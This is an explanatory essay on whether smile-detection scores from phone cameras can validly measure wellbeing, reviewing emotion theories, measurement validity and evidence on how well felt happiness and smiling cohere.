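# Facial expression as a measure of wellbeing in systems that optimize users' emotions

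## What a face-based wellbeing score claims to measure

Facial expression analysis is the attempt to infer what people feel from how their faces move. Psychologists did this by eye for most of a century, and software now does it from video. The software usually returns a number. If someone reads that number as a sign of how the person feels, it is a face score. Some researchers want to use face scores to measure wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for them. A company could go further and build an affect-optimizing system, a product that chooses its outputs to raise a measure of the user's inferred feelings.

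A phone can do most of this. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) used the front cameras of volunteers' phones to record eight-second clips after the volunteers unlocked them, and a neural network to rate the smiling in each clip. The team, at Google Research, hopes for real-time monitoring of wellbeing across society and for personalized interventions. Their project only measured smiles, but a video feed could use a smile score after every item to move whatever produced a smile up the ranking.

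Suppose the user's average smile score has risen by a fifth after a month. This increase shows that the feed has improved the user's life only if five things are true.

1. The camera registers the movement. When the lip corners rise, the video shows it, whatever the light or the angle of the phone.
2. The software labels the movement correctly, so that a smile counts as a smile and a grimace does not.
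3. The label matches what the person feels. Someone whom the software marks as happy is happy at that moment.
4. Momentary feelings track wellbeing. People with more pleasant moments have, by and large, lives that go better for them.
5. All of this survives optimization. The score keeps its meaning once a system is working to raise it.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and even strong links can combine into a poor measure. In a simple linear model with independent errors at each step, the correlations multiply. If the four links from face to wellbeing each had a correlation of 0.8, which psychologists would regard as very strong, the correlation between the score and wellbeing would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, even before any system started optimizing the score.

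### Describing a smile without interpreting it

Researchers use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) to record facial movements without interpreting them. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published it in 1978 and revised it in 2002. It breaks visible movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to the contraction of one or more muscles. Coders train for many weeks to recognize these units. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) stresses that the system is purely descriptive. A code records that the brows came down, but not whether the person was angry, puzzled or looking into the sun.

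Two action units matter most for smiles. In action unit 12, the zygomaticus major muscle pulls the lip corners outward and up. *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* describes action unit 6, in which the muscle around the eye lifts the cheeks. This narrows the eye opening, causes bags or wrinkles beneath the eye, and may produce crow's feet. A smile with both action units is called a Duchenne smile, after the nineteenth-century French neurologist who described it. Many researchers have treated it as the sign of real enjoyment, though theorists disagree about whether any smile directly reflects what a person feels.

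"Smile score" can refer to different numbers. In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, a certified coder who didn't know the hypotheses watched muted recordings and rated the intensity of action units 6 and 12 separately on a six-point scale. A second coder repeated a quarter of the work as a check. AFFDEX, the commercial software used in *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, defines a smile as action unit 12 alone, so it counts Duchenne smiles and other smiles equally. Poh and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability their network assigns to a face smiling. This is closer to a measure of the network's confidence than of how strongly a muscle contracts, and the two don't necessarily increase together.

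Whether software has labeled a face correctly depends on what the label is checked against. A trained coder can check a label such as "lip corners raised" by looking at the picture, but "happy" is usually checked against the word human raters gave the same picture. Such an observer label records how the face looks to other people. Software that reproduces it perfectly agrees with the raters, but has not been checked against the person's own report of how they felt.

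### From the smile to the feeling

Moving from an observed smile to an unobserved feeling is what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. It requires the probability that a person is happy given that they are smiling. That is easy to confuse with the probability that a person smiles given that they are happy, which is what an experimenter finds out by cheering people up and filming them. Bayes' rule connects the two:

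P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) / P(smile)

In an invented example, a person smiles in 60% of their happy moments and 30% of all other moments. If they are happy 40% of the time, the probability that a given smile comes from a happy moment is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57%. If they go through a bad patch and are happy only 10% of the time, but smile at the same rates in happy and other moments, the probability falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or 18%. An app that treats every smile alike would therefore be most misleading during the bad patch, when people would most want it to work.

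"Happy" is also ambiguous, because ordinary speech runs together three things that psychologists separate. Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant, and how activated or calm, a person feels at a given moment. Barrett and colleagues treat it as part of every waking moment. An emotion is an episode that people put in a category, such as anger at a cancelled train or pride in a child's recital. A mood lasts for hours or days and need not be about anything. A two-second smile could be evidence of pleasant affect or of an episode of amusement, but it provides very little evidence of mood unless someone collects many such observations throughout the day.

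### What wellbeing consists of, and how people report it

Statistical offices have had to define wellbeing in order to survey it. The usual definition is in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. The guidelines define subjective wellbeing as life evaluation, affect, and eudaimonia, which is the sense that one is living well and that what one does has meaning. They also include subjective wellbeing in a broader notion of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety and social connections. A face score is a candidate measure only of the subjective part.

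Life evaluation is the simplest to ask about. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and people answer from 0 to 10. A similar question about how worthwhile they find the things they do covers eudaimonia. According to the instructions to interviewers, the life satisfaction question is meant to elicit a considered judgement, not the respondent's current emotional state. But *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* points out that people probably construct the answer only when asked, and may rely on their current mood or whatever comes to mind.

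Affect takes more work, because it changes from hour to hour. The cheapest approach is to ask about yesterday. The OECD module has nine such questions, each answered from 0 to 10. Four concern pleasant states (happy, calm, joyful, and whether the person smiled or laughed a lot) and five concern unpleasant ones (worried, sad, angry, tired, stressed). Affect balance is the mean of the pleasant answers minus the mean of the unpleasant ones:

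affect balance = mean(pleasant items) − mean(unpleasant items)

A respondent who averages 6 on the pleasant items and 4 on the unpleasant ones has a balance of +2, on a scale from −10 to +10. The guidelines score the two separately because a person can feel a lot of both in one day. A smile counter most closely matches the question about smiling and laughing, which is one of nine items in one of three components. Even a perfect smile counter would miss worry and probably most feelings of calm.

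In experience sampling, participants receive an alert, on a phone for instance, and rate how they feel right then, so the ratings don't rely on memories of the previous day. *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being* credits the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Reed Larson with creating the method. *The Role of Affect Spin* reports that earlier studies typically collected four to nine ratings a day over several consecutive days. The term "ecological momentary assessment" covers this and other repeated real-time measurement in people's normal surroundings. Experience sampling is the natural choice for checking a face score because the camera recording and the rating can cover the same minute, but it repeatedly interrupts people.

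The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues designed as an alternative, needs only one sitting. Participants first write a diary that divides the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast, the commute or writing a report, and notes when each began and ended. They then rate how they felt in each episode. *As cold as a fish?* explains that the diary stays private and that writing it before rating anything is meant to stop people from dwelling on the memorable parts. According to *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, the original version, completed on paper, took 45 to 75 minutes, so researchers mostly used it with small samples.

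Because the episodes have lengths, a researcher can weight each feeling by its duration:

average affect = Σ (duration × rating) / Σ duration

Suppose a person rates eight hours of work at −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, two hours with friends at +3, and the other six waking hours at 0. The hourly average is (−8 + 6) / 16, slightly below zero. A camera that records only in the ten minutes after someone unlocks a phone, as in the Google project, would catch little of the work and perhaps less of the time with friends, so its average would measure how the person looks while using a phone.

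All these methods are forms of self-report, and the OECD guidelines do not allow one member of a household to answer for another. A face score comes close to breaking this rule, because software supplies the answer instead of the person. Self-report also has faults. People must put their feelings into words, which some find very difficult (a condition called alexithymia), and some do not notice what they feel. But Barrett and colleagues argue that every available measure of emotion depends on human judgement at some point, including bodily measures, because someone first had to decide which heartbeats counted as signs of fear. So a mismatch between a face score and a self-report does not by itself prove the self-report right, but the maker of the score still needs to explain it.

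### Validity and reliability

Wellbeing, like intelligence and socioeconomic status, can't be observed directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls such things unobservable theoretical constructs. Measuring one requires a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions that links the construct to something observable. The crudest model treats the two as equal, as when an analyst uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. Using a smile score to measure wellbeing does this twice, by equating wellbeing with momentary affect and momentary affect with smiling. Stating these assumptions explicitly allows people to test them.

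A measure is valid to the degree that it captures what its users think it captures. One kind of evidence for validity is agreement with a criterion, a standard people already accept. The obvious criterion for momentary feeling is what the person reports at that moment. The criterion for wellbeing might be life satisfaction, or a later outcome that wellbeing ought to predict. When researchers do not agree on a single standard, they look for convergent validity, which is correlation with other measures of the same construct. A face score meant to track affect should correlate with ratings from experience sampling and the day reconstruction method.

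Product teams are more likely to skip testing discriminant validity, which is whether a score is independent of measures of other things. The smiles a system detects might depend on politeness, the presence of company, talkativeness or camera quality. If a score rises every time the user joins a video call and stays flat when the user is contentedly alone, it is measuring company. A high correlation with happiness would not rule this out, since people may also be happier in company. Ruling it out requires comparing moments that differ in feeling but not in company.

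*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which takes its scheme from Jacobs and Wallach, adds content validity, which is whether a measure covers all the relevant aspects of the construct. No experiment is needed to see that a smile count lacks it. A smile count does not measure purpose in life, so it cannot be a complete measure of wellbeing, even if it meets the other criteria. The same scheme includes hypothesis validity, which is whether the measurements agree with what people already know about the construct. For example, if a wellbeing score did not fall after a bereavement, there would be reason to doubt it.

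Reliability is a different matter. It concerns whether a measure gives the same result when one repeats it under the same conditions. The difference is clearest with a little notation. Let a be a person's true affect, b a constant bias and ε a random error that averages zero. Then each reading is

reading = a + b + ε

Averaging enough readings removes the random error ε but leaves the bias b. Jacobs and Wallach make this point using the measurement of height. If everyone keeps their shoes on, a thousand careful readings will agree closely, but all of them will include the heel. Software is especially prone to this sort of error. A fixed network returns the same number every time it is run on the same clip, so its repeatability is perfect, but it may still count every polite smile at a shop counter as joy. Reliability does limit validity, however. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation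 with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score that varies widely at random cannot be very valid.

Barrett and colleagues use "reliability" to mean how consistently a facial configuration accompanies an emotion, for example how often happy people smile. They also ask for specificity (the configuration should not accompany other states), generalizability across settings and populations, and validity, by which they mean independent evidence that the person was in that state. They would call a pattern of movement an "emotional expression" only if it strongly met all four criteria, and would otherwise use a plain description such as "smile".

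### Three uses of the same number

How valid a score must be depends on how it will be used. Describing a population requires the least validity. Random errors in individual readings average out over thousands of people, and if the bias b is the same in two groups, it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The OECD relies on averaging for its questions about yesterday, which it considers unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. The assumption of equal bias is the weak point, because if one group smiles more out of courtesy, or one day of the week involves more company, a difference in courtesy or company will be mistaken for a difference in wellbeing.

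Adapting to one user is harder, for instance when an app offers a break or a different playlist because the score has dropped. A correlation across people does not justify this, because people who smile more could be happier on average even if a given person's good and bad days look much the same on camera. The evidence has to come from following individuals over time and checking that each person's score moves with their own reports. Errors can't be averaged out across people, so a single wrong reading can trigger a wrong response.

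Using the score as a system's objective requires much stronger evidence than any other use, because the system then searches for whatever raises the score. For example, one video might leave viewers better off by 2 units and raise the smile score by 2, while another does nothing for their wellbeing but gets a reflexive laugh and raises the score by 5. The second video would only slightly distort a population survey, but a feed that ranks by smile score would keep putting it and similar videos at the top. A correlation in ordinary use, even a strong one within each individual, is therefore not enough. The developer needs evidence that the changes the system makes to raise the score also raise wellbeing, including when it shows videos it had not yet found when the score was validated.

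## What the rival theories say a smile shows

Software that detects a smile and reports happiness relies on some theory of why people smile. Psychologists disagree about which theory is right, and the rival theories make different predictions about what expressions a phone would record. Supporters of basic emotion theory think a smile is part of the evolved response that makes up happiness. Constructionists think a smile is one of many expressions a happy person might make, and that its meaning depends on the situation. Supporters of the behavioural ecology view think people smile to influence other people, whatever they feel.

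### Basic emotion theory

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* traces basic emotion theory to early proposals of innate "affect programs", which produce a recognizable expression when triggered. Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard developed the idea into a research programme. Emotion Researcher's *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions* explains their view that emotions help people respond to threats and opportunities that mattered in evolution, such as a child's cry or a hostile rival. Ekman's six emotions became the standard list: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The proposed expression of happiness is the Duchenne smile.

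The best-known argument for the theory comes from a study of the Fore, who live in a remote part of Papua New Guinea. Ekman's team read them short stories and asked them to show how their face would look if they were the person in the story. The team then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose one of six emotion words for each face. According to Barrett and colleagues, the students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. They did much worse on surprise (27%) and fear (18%), where guessing would give 17%. If smiles were an arbitrary convention, as words are, the students should have done no better than chance on happiness. But the Fore were posing, so the results are evidence that both groups have a similar idea of what a happy face looks like. They don't establish whether people make that face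 when they are happy.

Ekman explained much of the variation in facial expressions by display rules, the social norms that lead people to mask, exaggerate or fake an expression, such as smiling at a party or looking sad at a funeral. On his theory, someone who feels an emotion and isn't disguising it should still show the standard face. In one experiment, Japanese and American participants made similar faces at a disgusting film when they watched it in private, but different faces in a social situation. Ekman concluded that biology governed the private faces and culture the public ones.

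The psychologist James Russell criticizes this reasoning in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), an exchange in which supporters of all three theories answered questions from the philosopher Andrea Scarantino. Russell points out that nobody had specified a display rule before the experiment, or shown that the Japanese participants followed one and the Americans didn't. If a theorist can explain every missing smile after the fact by citing a display rule, no observation can count against the theory.

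Later supporters have changed the theory a great deal. *Emotional Expression* (2019), a review by Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and others, reports dozens of new studies in which people signal more than 20 emotions through patterns that unfold over time and go beyond the face. In the 2015 debate, Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. People convey gratitude by touch, for example, and awe mainly by voice. Three other emotions all involve a smile, so a measure that tracked only the lip corners would record them as the same event. Proud people also tilt the head back and expand their posture, embarrassed people lower the head and look away, and people feeling love hold eye contact and tilt the head sideways.

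Keltner and Cordaro also concede that the predicted facial movements correlate only weakly with people's reports of what they feel, at about .25 to .40, which means the movements account for about 6% to 16% of the variation in those reports. They attribute this partly to method, since participants often report their feelings some time afterwards and laboratories rarely provoke real terror or rage. Cowen's group has since used neural networks to look for finer patterns, including in six million videos. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

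### Constructionism

Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known constructionist, thinks the brain builds each instance of emotion from the current situation and past experience. On this view, "anger" names a varied category with no standard facial expression. An angry person who wants to get past an obstacle might do best to scowl, smile, or keep a straight face, depending on who is standing in the way. Barrett considers this variation normal, while basic emotion theorists treat it as a departure from a template.

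*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The woman is Serena Williams, just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Most psychologists would agree that context changes how people read such a face. Barrett makes the stronger claim that the face has no emotional meaning of its own, and that whatever meaning it has comes from its relation to everything else going on.

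Barrett's strongest argument is that much of the agreement in experiments that seemed to show universal recognition came from giving participants a short list of answers. In a large meta-analysis from 2002, 95% of the studies used such a list, usually of emotion words. Participants in Western countries picked the expected answer about 85% of the time, and those in less similar cultures about 72%. But a participant who thinks a scowling man is confused, or groaning at a bad pun, can't choose that answer if it isn't on the list. When people can answer freely, they agree far less, and may read the same scowl as sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone.

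Russell, also a constructionist, would break emotions into components and ask which of them moves the face. In the debate, he suggests that the wide eyes of the "fear face" come from scanning the surroundings for a way out. In one experiment, people watching a horror film clip reported fear but rarely made the face, and they had no need to look for an exit. This proposal is easier to test than a general appeal to context, which can explain any result unless constructionists state beforehand which context should produce which face. Russell finds the same fault in display rules.

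### The behavioural ecology view

Alan Fridlund, who originated the view, treats a facial display as a move in a negotiation. A threat face signals that an attack may follow unless the other party changes course, and a smile makes friendly contact more likely. The main argument for the view is evolutionary. An animal whose face automatically revealed its inner state would give useful information to its rivals, so natural selection should favour displays that serve the animal making them. Scarantino objects that the same reasoning applies to intentions, since an animal that reveals what it will do next also gives its rivals useful information. Fridlund replies that displays signal what might happen next without committing anyone to it, and that signalling an action is often easier and safer than carrying it out.

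Carlos Crivelli, who has developed the view with Fridlund, supplied some of the field evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping "fear face" as a threat. Field studies by José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who has also worked with Crivelli, found that intensely happy people, such as winning athletes, rarely smiled except when interacting with someone else.

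Fridlund doesn't accept that faces convey happiness, because he knows of no scientific way to confirm whether a person is happy. If his wife comes indoors and scowls when he asks about the weather, he learns about the weather from her face. Keltner and Cordaro think he separates intention from feeling too sharply. They expect the two usually to go together, so that a person who signals friendliness tends to feel friendly. If they are right, a smile could be useful evidence of affect even though its function is social. A developer would have to measure how often the intention and the feeling don't match.

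### Someone alone with a phone

Suppose a woman is alone on her sofa watching videos she enjoys. A friend then video-calls her, and her mood stays the same. The table shows what each theory implies about the smiles a camera would record.

| Theory | Alone with the videos | On the call, in the same mood | What a smile count mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early basic emotion theory | She smiles, since no display rule applies | She may smile more or less than she feels like smiling | Enjoyment, most accurately in private |
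| Later basic emotion theory | She sometimes smiles | Her voice, gaze and posture help to separate amusement from embarrassment or affection | Enjoyment, but weakly |
| Constructionism | She may smile, laugh or sit still, depending on her habits and the video | Her face varies with the conversation | Nothing consistent, unless the software also takes account of her and the situation |
| Behavioural ecology view | She rarely smiles, unless she imagines company | She smiles often | Company, real or imagined |

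A private recording of a smile is the best possible evidence of how someone feels under Ekman's early theory, but close to the worst under Fridlund's. A product team could test which theory better fits its own users by checking whether their smile scores rise during calls when their reported mood does not.

Someone alone in a room may still be interacting with others on a screen, reading a friend's messages or choosing a reply. Fridlund also holds that solitary people often smile at people they imagine. That is plausible, but it makes his view hard to refute, as display rules did for Ekman's, because a critic can rarely prove that a smiling person was imagining nobody. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing who the participant believes is watching or sharing the experience.

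### Four tests for reading an emotion from a face

Barrett and colleagues tried to set the theories aside and ask whether the evidence is good enough to justify inferring people's emotions from their faces. The five researchers came from different backgrounds, and some had earlier published work that took the standard expressions for granted. They assessed the evidence for reliability, specificity, generalizability and validity. For the first two, they adapted thresholds proposed by Jonathan Haidt and Keltner, under which 70% to 90% is strong evidence, 40% to 69% is moderate, and 20% to 39% is weak. Keltner is a leading basic emotion theorist, so these thresholds are unlikely to be biased against that theory.

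Scowling falls in the weak range for reliability as a sign of anger. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says that people scowl on average about 25% of the time when angry. At other times they might cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. A detector that caught every scowl would therefore still miss about three-quarters of angry moments. A meta-analysis of spontaneous expressions gives a similar average, 22%, for the six emotions together.

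Specificity matters as well, because a person who scowled all day would pass this test perfectly. But most published studies don't report how often people make the face without the emotion, for instance when they are confused or concentrating, so specificity is largely unknown. Suppose someone is angry in 5% of their waking moments, scowls in 25% of those, and scowls in 5% of the rest. The probability that a given scowl means anger is then 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0475), or 21%. People can also produce a Duchenne smile deliberately when they aren't happy, and often do so to show submission or friendliness.

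In 2019, Barrett and colleagues could not find a single study that measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in small, remote societies during emotional episodes. This is a large gap in the evidence on generalizability, and the Fore research does not fill it because the participants were posing.

Validity is the hardest to establish because it requires independent evidence that the person really has the emotion. In one early experiment, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a cookie and then took it away. The babies scowled, and the researchers called this an expression of anger. But the babies could have been confused or just distressed, and members of the same team later concluded that such movements went with distress in general. Bodily measurements can't reliably identify the emotion either. When people are angry, their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, may rise, fall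 or stay the same.

Taken strictly, then, the validity test is one that nothing can currently pass, and a face score can only be checked against self-reports.

These tests also explain why good face-tracking is not enough, since software can detect a movement perfectly and still get its meaning wrong. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) mentions a Canon subsidiary in Beijing that set its office doors in 2020 to open when someone grinned. The doors needed only to detect the movement, so an employee in a terrible mood could get in by grinning. An app that turns the same grin into a happiness rating must also infer how the person feels, and better cameras will not make that inference more reliable.

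Barrett and colleagues conclude that the standard facial configurations are neither reliable nor specific enough to show what a person is feeling, though they accept that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict.

### Actors' faces and the faces that babies see

Many studies of expression have asked ordinary people to pose after a brief prompt, such as being told that someone has insulted them and they are very angry. Such prompts invite stereotypes. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau et al., 2021) instead used photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 categories of emotion, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. The researchers then used machine learning to test whether the movements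 matched the categories.

The actors' expressions were moderately reliable and specific only for fear, happiness and surprise. A second group of participants rated the photographs with and without the scenarios, and the scenarios changed which emotions they saw. The reliability result counts against software that claims to detect a long list of emotions, but less so against a smile score, because happiness was one of the three. But actors choose expressions that will communicate with an audience, so their success at portraying happiness doesn't show that happy people look like that when nobody is watching.

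A study from November 2026 measured how often the proposed universal expressions appear in daily life. According to KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*, Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and colleagues analysed monthly, hour-long home recordings of infants aged 6 to 17 months. The babies seldom had a full face in view. Happiness was the most common exact match to a proposed expression, but it appeared only 12% of the time when a full face was visible.

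Hoemann argues that babies must therefore learn about emotion from much more than standard faces, including words, touch and gestures. The rarity of these faces is evidence against the view that they are frequent, dependable signals in ordinary homes. It is weaker evidence about whether a smile indicates happiness, because a rare sign can be accurate and the researchers counted faces without checking what the adults felt. Later basic emotion theorists wouldn't expect many exact matches with the standard faces. For a developer, the more useful lesson is that a system trained on exaggerated expressions will mostly encounter other kinds of face.

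### Whether machine learning can settle the dispute

In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues argue that machine learning has not settled this dispute by finding natural categories in large collections of faces. They argue that models return the assumptions people build into them. Northeastern Global News describes an example from 2005, when emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for boredom, politeness or any other state that wasn't on the list.

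Most such systems use supervised learning. People give each example a label from a fixed set, and the model learns to predict that label. High accuracy shows that the faces contain information about the labels, but it doesn't show that the labels pick out real kinds of emotion. If wine tasters consistently labelled some wines "masculine" and others "feminine", a model could learn to sort them, but this wouldn't show that wines have genders. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* adds that psychologists of expression were already working with pictures of faces and lists of emotion words, which suited machine learning very well.

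Unsupervised learning looks for groups in data without using labels. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) examined both methods on data about the brain, the body and subjective experience to test whether either could discover the true categories of emotion. Removing the labels removes one assumption, but researchers still decide what to measure, what counts as similar and often how many groups to look for. Le Mau and colleagues used both methods on the actors' faces and found variable expressions with each.

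The argument has limits. Researchers can't use a model to prove that happiness is a natural kind, but they can test whether its face score predicts what people say they feel on new data, and the model can fail that test. Cowen's work on reaction videos is less open to the charge of circularity than a classifier trained on strangers' opinions, because his team relates the faces to the emotional experiences of the people making them. A product team doesn't need to know what emotions ultimately are if it can check the score against reports from its own users.

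### The replies to the critics

Basic emotion theorists think their opponents are attacking an old version of the theory. Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019) were replying to Crivelli and Fridlund, who had written of the theory's "last stands". They accuse the pair of concentrating on six facial expressions, ignoring large bodies of evidence, and relying on single "critical tests" of a theory with many parts. Cowen and others make a similar complaint about Barrett's review, arguing that testing the six standard faces doesn't test everything a face can show.

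Barrett and colleagues said they chose the six emotions because a literature search for them returned more than 700 entries, against fewer than 70 for a set of others including love, shame and guilt. They also looked at research on the other categories and found nothing that weakened their conclusions. Keltner's side still has a fair point about the theory, since evidence against six fixed faces doesn't refute a claim about voices, postures and timing. But that point doesn't support using a smile score. If the information lies in how the whole body moves over several seconds, software that reduces a clip to one number for the mouth discards most of it.

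Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, thinks much of the quarrel comes from confusing innate behaviours with emotion concepts. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, he argues that Ekman and Barrett are both right in their criticisms. He locates innate behaviours in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and related areas learn emotion concepts. On his account, a Duchenne smile is an innate behaviour, like laughing and vomiting, and none of these is itself an emotion. "Happiness" is a concept that people learn and apply to some of their own states.

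If Byrnes is right, Americans can recognize the Fore's smiles even though smiles vary in what they mean. His proposal leaves open what the word "emotion" should refer to, and some readers will feel that it sets aside how an emotion feels, which is the part they care about. It also gives little support to face scores. People under stress sometimes laugh, so a camera could detect an innate reaction perfectly and the score could still be wrong about whether the person would call themselves happy.

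### What the camps agree on

By 2015, neither Russell nor Keltner and Cordaro believed in a one-to-one match between faces and emotions. Fridlund rejected the question, arguing that nobody has defined "emotion" well enough to match it with anything, but he doesn't believe in standard emotional faces either. All of them think facial movements mean something, and that how faces move depends partly on who else is present and what the people involved want from each other. They also want research to move from posed photographs towards real interactions that unfold over time.

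The rival theorists still disagree about whether feeling happy ever makes people smile. In the debate, Scarantino asked Russell whether happiness might cause smiling in the way that smoking causes cancer, by making it more likely. Russell was willing to say it does if the evidence required it, but he knew of no evidence that had ruled out the other possible causes. If such evidence appeared, he would want to know what about happiness produces the smile, and under what conditions.

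## Checking whether felt happiness and smiling occur together

Russell wanted evidence that happiness makes people smile. Experimenters can collect some of it by cheering people up, asking how happy they feel and filming their faces. This tests coherence, the degree to which a felt emotion and its supposed expression occur together or rise and fall together. Smiling coheres well with amusement but seems to cohere considerably less with other kinds of happiness, and researchers still disagree about how much less.

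There is less evidence than one might expect on whether felt happiness and smiling occur together. Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) point out in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* that most research on emotional expressions is about how people perceive them in others, and much less is about how people produce them.

### How an experiment tests coherence

*Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) traces the laboratory method back to 1924 and describes four steps. The experimenter induces an emotion, for instance by playing a comedy clip. Participants report what they felt, which shows whether the clip worked. A coder then scores the video of each face, or electrodes on the cheek record activity in the smiling muscle, a technique called electromyography (EMG) that can pick up contractions too small to see. Finally, the researchers calculate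 how closely the reports match the faces.

Field researchers wait for something to happen, such as a win at the Olympics, instead of inducing an emotion themselves. The setting is more natural, but they have less control over what people feel, how strongly and when.

Researchers can do the final calculation in several ways. The simplest is a correlation between people, in which everyone watches the same clip and the researchers check whether those who report more amusement also smile more. Another is to count how many people smile at a single joke. The third is to show each person many jokes, correlate that person's ratings with their smiles, and average the results across people. Reisenzein and colleagues consider this within-person correlation the most informative of the three and the correlation between people the least. They left out studies that reported only a difference in group averages,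 which can arise when a few people smile broadly and the rest don't smile at all.

### Why the two designs disagree

People differ in how readily they smile when amused, and some can enjoy a whole comedy without smiling. They also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. These differences obscure the link between smiling and feeling when researchers compare people with each other. Comparing each person only with themselves removes most of this variation.

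A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Let a person's smiling on some occasion be

smiling = a + b × feeling + error

where a is how much that person smiles in general. Within one person a is constant, so it can't affect the correlation. Suppose that this correlation is .70. Now compare many people on a single occasion, with the same spread of feelings, and suppose that differences in a double the variance in smiling. The correlation falls to .70/√2, or about .49, although everyone's smiles follow their own feelings as closely as before.

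Sex accounts for some of the variation in how much people smile. LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck (2003), in *The Contingent Smile*, combined 448 effect sizes from 162 research reports and found that women and adolescent girls smile more than men and boys, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. If women smile more at the same level of happiness, a study that pools the sexes will understate how well smiles track feelings within each sex.

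Another weakness of many studies that compare people is that they relate each participant's total smiles over a whole film to a single overall rating. A participant could fit the pattern perfectly even if they smiled only when they didn't feel happy.

An app that adapts to one user relies on that person smiling more when they feel happier. A company that ranks its users by happiness needs happier users to smile more than less happy ones, and for amusement this link between people is usually weaker than the link within one person.

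### Amusement and other kinds of happiness

"Happiness" in Ekman's theory covers several pleasant emotions. Reisenzein and colleagues separated amusement from the others, which were mainly joy and sensory pleasure in the studies they reviewed.

| | Amusement | Other positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people | Typically .32 to .57 | .09 to .60 |
| Share of people who smile | 57% at a joke, 90% at an unexpected funny event | No figures |
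| Average correlation within a person | .56 to .73 | .04 to .36 |

The .60 in the right-hand column comes from early work by Ekman's team, which used films that probably amused people. Without that figure, the highest for other positive emotions is .42.

A smile is quite good evidence of amusement. Suppose software guesses whether someone is more or less amused than usual by checking whether they are smiling more or less than usual. If amusement and smiling both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .70 between them makes the guess right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Whether people smile also depends on the situation. Individual jokes produced Duchenne smiles, with raised cheeks as well as raised lip corners, in only 23% of participants, while an experimenter clowning around in person produced them in everyone.

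The low figures for other positive emotions are harder to interpret. Defenders of Ekman's theory can say that the emotions were too weak to show on the face, that participants suppressed their expressions, or that the methods were poor. Reisenzein and colleagues doubt all three explanations. Similar methods find high coherence for amusement, even when people are only moderately amused. Coherence is also typically low when people are alone, when suppression should matter least.

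But the within-person evidence on these emotions comes from only three studies. Two measured responses to standard photographs, and one of those also used sounds and words. The third asked people to imagine happy scenes. A pleasant photograph probably doesn't produce much joy, so the correlations of .04 to .36 may reflect the photographs as much as joy itself. The link between joy and smiling may not be so weak in a parent meeting a child at the airport.

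The high figures for amusement may also partly reflect social influences. People smile and laugh more at jokes when someone else is there, particularly a friend, even if they don't find the jokes any funnier. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that amusement might occur with smiling even when people are alone because most humour is itself social. This would fit Fridlund's view, since someone watching a comedian alone is still in a kind of company.

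### One set of numbers, two conclusions

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is the largest attempt to measure coherence between emotions and facial expressions. It reports three meta-analyses covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The first included only studies that used the Facial Action Coding System and looked for the full predicted expression. The average effect size for co-occurrence was .13, where 1 would mean that the expression always accompanied the emotion. It rose to .23 when Durán and Fernández-Dols added partial expressions and other coding systems. The third meta-analysis found an average correlation of .30 between how strong an emotion people reported and how strong an expression they showed. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

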